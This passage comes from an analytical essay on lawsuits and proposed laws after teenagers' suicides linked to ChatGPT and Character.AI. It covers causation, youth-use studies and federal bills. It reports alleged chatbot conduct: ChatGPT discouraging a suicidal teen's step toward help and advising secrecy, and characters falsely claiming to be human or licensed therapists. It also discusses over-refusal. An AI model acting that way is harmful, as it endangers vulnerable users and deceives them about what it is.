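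Last, they argue that Adam would then probably have lived. OpenAI's defense is strongest on this point. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. OpenAI said he had shown risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts, and that he had told ChatGPT he had reached out to people who ignored him. Parts of the complaint support this. Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and that he had once tried to let his mother see an injury and she said nothing.

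Adam's earlier risk of suicide does not defeat the claim, because the law also protects vulnerable people, but it does make it more likely that he would have died without ChatGPT. His parents' best reply is the exchange of March 27, when Adam said he wanted someone to stop him and ChatGPT discouraged the one step he proposed.

### Suicide as an intervening cause

Even if ChatGPT contributed, OpenAI can argue that Adam's own act broke the legal chain between the company's conduct and his death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks this chain, with exceptions. For example, a hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient may still be liable because it had a duty to prevent the suicide.

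In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeals court held that liability for a suicide depends on the defendant's state of mind. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A careless defendant generally is not liable unless the carelessness produced an impulse that the person could not control. The parents' new allegations of intent could therefore affect liability as well as damages. However, deciding to loosen a rule differs from intending to distress users, and the parents would have to persuade a court to treat them alike.

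OpenAI could also cite Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988). In that case, the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, because they were not professional therapists and he was not in their custody. OpenAI might argue that a chatbot company is even less like a therapist than a pastor is. The parents can answer that the pastors had not put a product on the market, and that OpenAI's safeguards were meant to reduce the risk of suicide. Because OpenAI had prepared for that risk, it would be hard to describe a suicide as an unexpected interruption in the chain of causation.

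### What could establish the counterfactual

Nobody can observe what Adam would have done with a different chatbot. Laura Reiley, whose daughter Sophie confided in ChatGPT before her own death by suicide, told WKBW that her family "won't and can't know" whether Sophie would otherwise have been more inclined to confide in a person. A civil jury needs to find only that causation is more likely than not, so this uncertainty does not end the Raine case.

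The complete transcripts are the most obvious evidence. They could show whether Adam's plans hardened after particular replies, or whether he had already made up his mind before the chats and ignored advice to seek help. OpenAI says the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the transcripts to the court under seal. According to OpenAI, the family had chosen by December 2025 to keep only a portion sealed. Experts could also feed Adam's messages to a version of the model with stricter rules to see what it would have replied, but this would not show how he would have reacted. A jury would have to judge that from the accounts of people who knew him and from how he had responded when someone did step in.

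Research on interrupted attempts gives the parents some support. In a 1978 study, Richard Seiden followed up 515 people who had been physically stopped from attempting suicide in San Francisco. On average more than 25 years later, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. Suicidal crises often pass, so interrupting an attempt can save a life for good. But the study did not test whether a message on a screen works as well as a person. Adam had also survived several attempts within weeks, which suggests that his crisis was lasting longer than most.

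### Studies of young people's chatbot use

There is still little research on general causation. Ryan McBain of RAND, a policy research institute, led a 2025 study in which researchers asked three leading chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. He told Fortune (2025) that chatbots occupy a "gray zone" between treatment, advice and companionship, and that innocuous conversations "can evolve in various directions". His team asked each question on its own, so the study could not measure how a conversation changes as it goes on, which is what the Raines complain about.

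McBain also led a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, which JAMA Network Open published in November 2025. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and about 93% of those found the advice helpful. Many young people evidently value these conversations and would lose something under any rule that ended them. But their ratings do not show whether the advice was sound, and a survey is a poor way to study rare disasters.

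Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, according to a 404 Media report of November 2026. This does not show that chatbots make young people lonely, because lonely people may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as bullying or depression, may lead to both. About 93% of the sample had at least one strong friendship in person, so chatbots had not replaced human friends for most of them. Loneliness is also very different from suicide, and an average could hide serious harm to a few users.

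An experiment can give better evidence of causation than a survey, but only for whatever the researchers assign at random. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned 981 adults to different kinds of ChatGPT conversation for four weeks. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they chose how much to use it, so this finding has the same weakness as a survey. None of the participants were children. A more informative study might use OpenAI's records to compare similar users just before and after a change in the model's rules.

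### Changes to ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. *An update on our mental health-related work* (OpenAI, 2026) said that parents also receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use, and that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact whom OpenAI could notify. The company had also begun testing its models on long simulated conversations about mental health, which addresses the weakness it admitted when the Raines sued.

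The parents think these measures are superficial. Families have to find the controls and switch them on, and children could still open an account without proving their age when the parents amended their complaint in October 2025. In the complaint, the parents also deny that the controls alert them when a child discusses suicide, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's description of the notifications. They cite a test in which a Washington Post reporter bypassed the controls within minutes. The test shows that a determined user could evade the controls in autumn 2025, but it does not measure how often the alerts reach parents in time or how the models behave late in a long conversation.

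The Raines could try to use the new controls as evidence that a safer design was feasible all along. California generally bars juries from treating a later safety improvement as proof of earlier negligence, but its Supreme Court held in Ault v. International Harvester (1974) that this rule does not cover strict liability.

### The other suits

In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, explained in its *Case Update* that the suits came from several counties and raised common questions. One judge handles the pretrial stages, but the cases remain separate, so each family still has to prove specific causation. By December 1, 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33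 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

Some of the lawsuits concern adults. One of the earlier suits blames GPT-4o for the mental illness and suicide of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

In their suit against OpenAI, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, may find causation easier to argue than the Raines do. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes him as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems, and adds that the police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, OpenAI cannot point to years of earlier risk. But the family may find the free speech defense harder to overcome, because they blame philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. His father told KQED's *Families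 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. This is a complaint about ideas, which Judge Conway kept outside product liability in Garcia's case.

State governments have taken a different route. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share the same lawyers and much of the same text. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

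The states cite suicides as examples of harm, but their claim that OpenAI misled the public depends mainly on what the company said and whether it was true. The states could probably win that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

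## What the parents asked of Congress and regulators

The parents wanted rules that would protect other children before they were harmed, in addition to the compensation a lawsuit can provide afterward. Three of them asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for such rules on September 16, 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later wrote the bill that several of these families came to prefer.

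### The Senate hearing

Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified alongside a mother who used the name Jane Doe. Doe said her son had harmed himself and become isolated after using Character.AI, and that he now lived in an institution, according to Axios' *Grieving parents press Congress to act on AI chatbots*. Garcia focused on how the company had designed its chatbots "to seem human" and to keep children talking. Raine said his family had believed ChatGPT was "a study tool" and had never thought about its dangers.

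Raine asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. Doe wanted chatbots to undergo safety testing and outside certification before release. She also asked Congress to protect families' right to sue because, she said, Character.AI had forced her claim into private arbitration under terms her son accepted at 15. Hawley said he had invited executives from Meta and other companies, but none came. Shortly before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was developing a ChatGPT for teenagers and technology to move under-18s off the adult version.

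*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025) contains the most detailed requests. Torney runs AI programs at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families. He asked for age checks to keep minors away from AI companions, liability for companies whose systems harm children, and mandatory safety testing with public reporting of failures. He also asked Congress to let states pass their own laws. A witness from the American Psychological Association also called for federal protections.

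Torney's evidence came largely from tests in which his colleagues posed as teenagers. Even when the testers clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm, Meta's chatbot responded appropriately in only about one conversation in five. This is a serious failure, but the tests did not measure how often real teenagers receive such replies. Torney concluded that no teenager should use any chatbot for mental health support until the models improve dramatically. He called the argument that refusing to talk could do harm "false and cynical", but his tests could not show whether it does, because the testers were not actually in distress.

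He also considered ChatGPT an AI companion whenever someone uses it for emotional support. If Congress adopted that view, a law on companions would cover ChatGPT, which Adam used, as well as the product Sewell used.

### The FTC inquiry

Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. A 6(b) order compels a company to supply information for a study without accusing it of breaking the law. The FTC asked how the companies test their chatbots for harm before and after release, make money from users' engagement, approve characters and enforce age limits. It also asked what they tell parents and what they do with personal information from conversations.

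These questions cover much of what the Character.AI settlements kept out of court. But the FTC cannot use a study to fine a company or make it change a product. It would have to bring a separate case to do that. It must also keep trade secrets out of any public report. Such studies can take years. In December 2020, the FTC ordered social media and video companies to answer questions, and it published its report in September 2024.

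The chatbot inquiry was still under way at the end of July 2026, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The EFF hoped the results would guide Congress. The inquiry does not appear to have led to a public report or an enforcement case by then.

### Barring minors: the GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The first version would have required all users of almost any chatbot to prove their age. In April 2026, the Judiciary Committee narrowed this requirement to users of AI companions. The bill's text bars minors only from companions, although Axios described it as a ban on chatbots for children.

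The committee-approved text of the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction with the user and meets one of two conditions. The first is that it shows persistent affection or engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is that it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

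The bill clearly covers Character.AI's Daenerys character. The company would have had to freeze Sewell's account until he proved he was an adult, and a typed birth date would not have been enough. He might have borrowed an adult's identification, but the law would at least have been a real obstacle. The bill also sets fines of up to $250,000 for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. This provision could cover the sexual conversations that product liability law fits poorly.

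ChatGPT is harder to classify. Adam confided his feelings to it for months, and a reply ending "Still your friend" looks like a simulated relationship. But the bill classifies whole chatbots rather than individual conversations, so if ChatGPT is a companion, OpenAI must keep every minor off it, including those who want help with geometry. OpenAI would probably argue that ChatGPT as a whole is an assistant, or offer teenagers a version that avoids acting like a friend. Such a version might have been the best outcome for Adam, who could still have used it for homework without it becoming his confidant. It could also go wrong if a cautious company made the chatbot change the subject whenever a teenager mentioned a feeling.

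One of the committee's edits would have made the bill less useful to the Raines. The original version punished companies for recklessly offering a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide. The new version applies only if the chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to attempt it. Advising a boy to hide his plans arguably encourages suicide, but proving that the advice induces suicide would be harder.

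### Parental controls: the CHATBOT Act

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), which relies on parents. The introduced version would let children under 13 use a chatbot only through a family account. For users aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent, obtain consent, and offer the parent a family account. Through that account, a parent could limit time, turn off notifications, restrict how long the chatbot remembers what a child has told it, and read a full record of the conversations.

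These duties apply to services that mainly provide a chatbot, so both Character.AI and ChatGPT would qualify. A company must act only if it knows a user is a minor, though knowledge "fairly implied" by the circumstances counts. The bill does not require age checks. OpenAI would have struggled to deny knowing Adam's age, because ChatGPT's memory feature had stored it. It is less clear what Character.AI knew about Sewell.

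Notice would probably have helped Sewell's parents, since even his therapist did not know about the app. They would have known what to ask about if they had received a request for consent. If they had agreed to the account but declined a family account, the company would still have had to keep the account's settings, including the time limit, at the most protective level. The bill does not specify how many minutes that limit would be.

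The Raines might well have given consent, because they thought ChatGPT was for schoolwork. The bill's protection would then have depended on whether they opened the record of Adam's chats. The bill requires the company to alert parents when a child tries to get around the controls, but not when a child talks about suicide, which is a strange omission in a bill written after these deaths. Adam's parents would have learned more from an alert about even one of the messages that OpenAI's software flagged than from a right to search months of chats about homework.

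### Disclosure

The GUARD Act's disclosure rules apply to all chatbots, whether the user is an adult or a child. A chatbot would have to state at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and it could not claim to be human when a user asked. The committee dropped a requirement to repeat that statement every 30 minutes. A chatbot also could not pose as a licensed professional, and it would have to remind users regularly that it does not provide psychological services.

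Sewell talked to a "licensed CBT therapist" character and to others that allegedly insisted they were real, so these rules would have changed what he read. The notice alone might have done little, because Character.AI already warned above its chats that everything characters said was made up. The ban on false answers matters more because it would stop characters from contradicting the notice.

Disclosure would probably have changed almost nothing for Adam. He does not seem to have thought that ChatGPT was a person, and it had already referred him to crisis services and other people many times. His parents object to what it did when he kept talking to it.

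### A duty of care: KOSA and the KIDS Act

The duty of care in the Senate's KOSA has an advantage over a list of required features because it can apply to designs nobody had thought of when Congress wrote the law. KOSA's sponsors first introduced it months before Character.AI released its chatbots to the public.

KOSA may nevertheless not cover ChatGPT at all. The version its sponsors reintroduced in 2025 covers video games, messaging apps, streaming services and online platforms, which it defines as services that mainly provide a forum for content from users. Character.AI somewhat resembles such a forum because its users create and share characters, but ChatGPT does not. Even if the duty applied to ChatGPT, KOSA would leave minors free to search for or request content, and OpenAI would say that Adam asked for what he received.

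If KOSA had covered Character.AI before Sewell downloaded the app, the company might have needed age checks and a proper response to talk of suicide. But the bill does not list these measures, so the company and the FTC would have had to work out what "reasonable" meant for a companion chatbot, probably in court.

The House's KIDS Act is milder and would require platforms to adopt "reasonable policies" on harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). KOSA's supporters consider this a weak substitute because a company can have a reasonable policy and still design a dangerous product. The KIDS Act adds parental controls for chatbots, so in the Raine case it would have much the same weakness as the CHATBOT Act.

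### Where the parents differed

In April 2026 the Raines, Garcia and Mandi Furniss, another mother who says a chatbot harmed her child, wrote to the leaders of the Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees. Hundreds of other people signed the letter. The parents wanted Congress to pass the GUARD Act, and they objected to proposals that would "place most of the burdens on kids and parents". They did not name the CHATBOT Act, which Cruz and Schatz had introduced days earlier with OpenAI's support, but Axios treated it as the likely target.

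Maurine Molak co-founded David's Legacy Foundation, which helped start ParentsSOS. The foundation endorsed the CHATBOT Act, praising it in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* for putting "parents in the driver's seat". That praise is nearly the opposite of the families' complaint about burdens, but a group can support both bills, and ParentsSOS itself is not on the list of supporters.

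ParentsSOS endorsed a model chatbot bill, promoted by EPIC, that would establish that chatbots are products. Garcia had to win that argument before Judge Conway, and such a law would spare other families from having to make it. None of the federal bills compared here would give families a new right to sue, although Doe and Torney had both asked Congress to hold companies accountable for harm.

Most of ParentsSOS's effort still went into KOSA. In November 2025 it rejected the House version, which lacked the duty of care and would have preempted state laws. Fairplay's *Survivor Parents 'Deeply Disappointed' in House Version of the Kids Online Safety* (2025) listed laws in Maryland, Nebraska, Texas and New York among those at risk. The group wanted the House to pass the Senate version, which by then had 68 sponsors.

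By June 2026 House negotiators had fixed one of these problems by revising the KIDS Act to let states pass stricter laws, including laws with a duty of care. On June 29, the day of the House vote, ten ParentsSOS members from seven families called the package "an important step" but insisted that Congress must still enact a duty of care. Their statement, in Fairplay's *KIDS Act Statement* (2026), does not mention chatbots. Molak and Todd Minor signed it, but Joann Bogard did not.

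These parents were more welcoming of the House package than KOSA's own sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal, who opposed it. Their position makes sense because they rely on state laws, and a weak federal law that leaves states alone does them little harm. In November, by contrast, they had faced one that could have undone years of work. The House package still carries some risk, because companies might cite the federal standard in court as proof that they had done enough. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, warned at the time that the bill would shield companies in this way.

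### Age checks, privacy and teenagers' access

The EFF accepted that the committee had improved the GUARD Act but still opposed it. It argued that age checks would tie people's private conversations to their identities and exclude adults without current identification or a bank account. It also objected that parents would have no say, so a family could not choose to let an isolated teenager use a chatbot to practice talking to people.

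The privacy objection is serious, because some users tell AI companions things they have told nobody else. The bill partly addresses it by limiting what companies may collect for age checks and forbidding them to sell that information. But companies would still have to verify users again periodically, so users would have to keep providing that information. The EFF's fear that the bill might cover a sympathetic customer service bot is less convincing, since the bill excludes chatbots that give only limited replies and cannot talk about anything outside a narrow purpose.

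The EFF had a different objection to the CHATBOT Act. In Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, it argued that Congress should not prescribe one system of supervision for every household. A 17-year-old would need a parent's permission to ask a chatbot a question he could freely type into a search engine. The full records would also attract hackers and could be used against family members in disputes. Because companies could be liable for users they should have known were minors, the EFF expected them to check ages anyway. It made a similar prediction about the House package in Mullin (2026), *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online*.

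The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, also opposes age checks for everyone and bans for minors. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) proposed a "child flag" instead. A parent would set it once on a child's device, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child. Adults would not need to prove their age. But Sewell would have been old enough for Character.AI under its age rating, so a flag on his phone might not have blocked the app. ITIF called the CHATBOT Act flawed but liked its emphasis on parents.

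The parents answer these groups mostly from their own experience. Raine did not know there was anything to supervise, and Doe told senators that many parents "have not had the time to catch up" with what the companies were doing. Torney reported that only 37% of parents whose teenagers used AI chatbots knew about it. These are good reasons to doubt a system that works only if parents are watching, but weaker reasons for a total ban, because companies could also make their chatbots safer for teenagers. ITIF itself wants policymakers to address children's conversations about suicide, so it shares some common ground with the parents on the failure that matters most in both deaths.

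### The bills in December 2026, and a California law

None of the four bills appears to have become law by December 5, 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, and K-12 Dive reported that House members introduced a companion bill the same day. The full Senate has not yet voted on the GUARD Act. The House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117.

On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that included KOSA and family accounts for chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The two chambers planned to negotiate in the fall but had reached no agreement by October 9, when Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that one House Republican hoped to add a minimum age for social media to any compromise. Bills that Congress does not pass by early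 January will lapse.

California acted sooner, passing SB 243, a companion chatbot law that Garcia had campaigned for. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The law covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, which may include ChatGPT. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that Parents RISE had asked him to sign, saying it could lead to a total ban on these products for minors.
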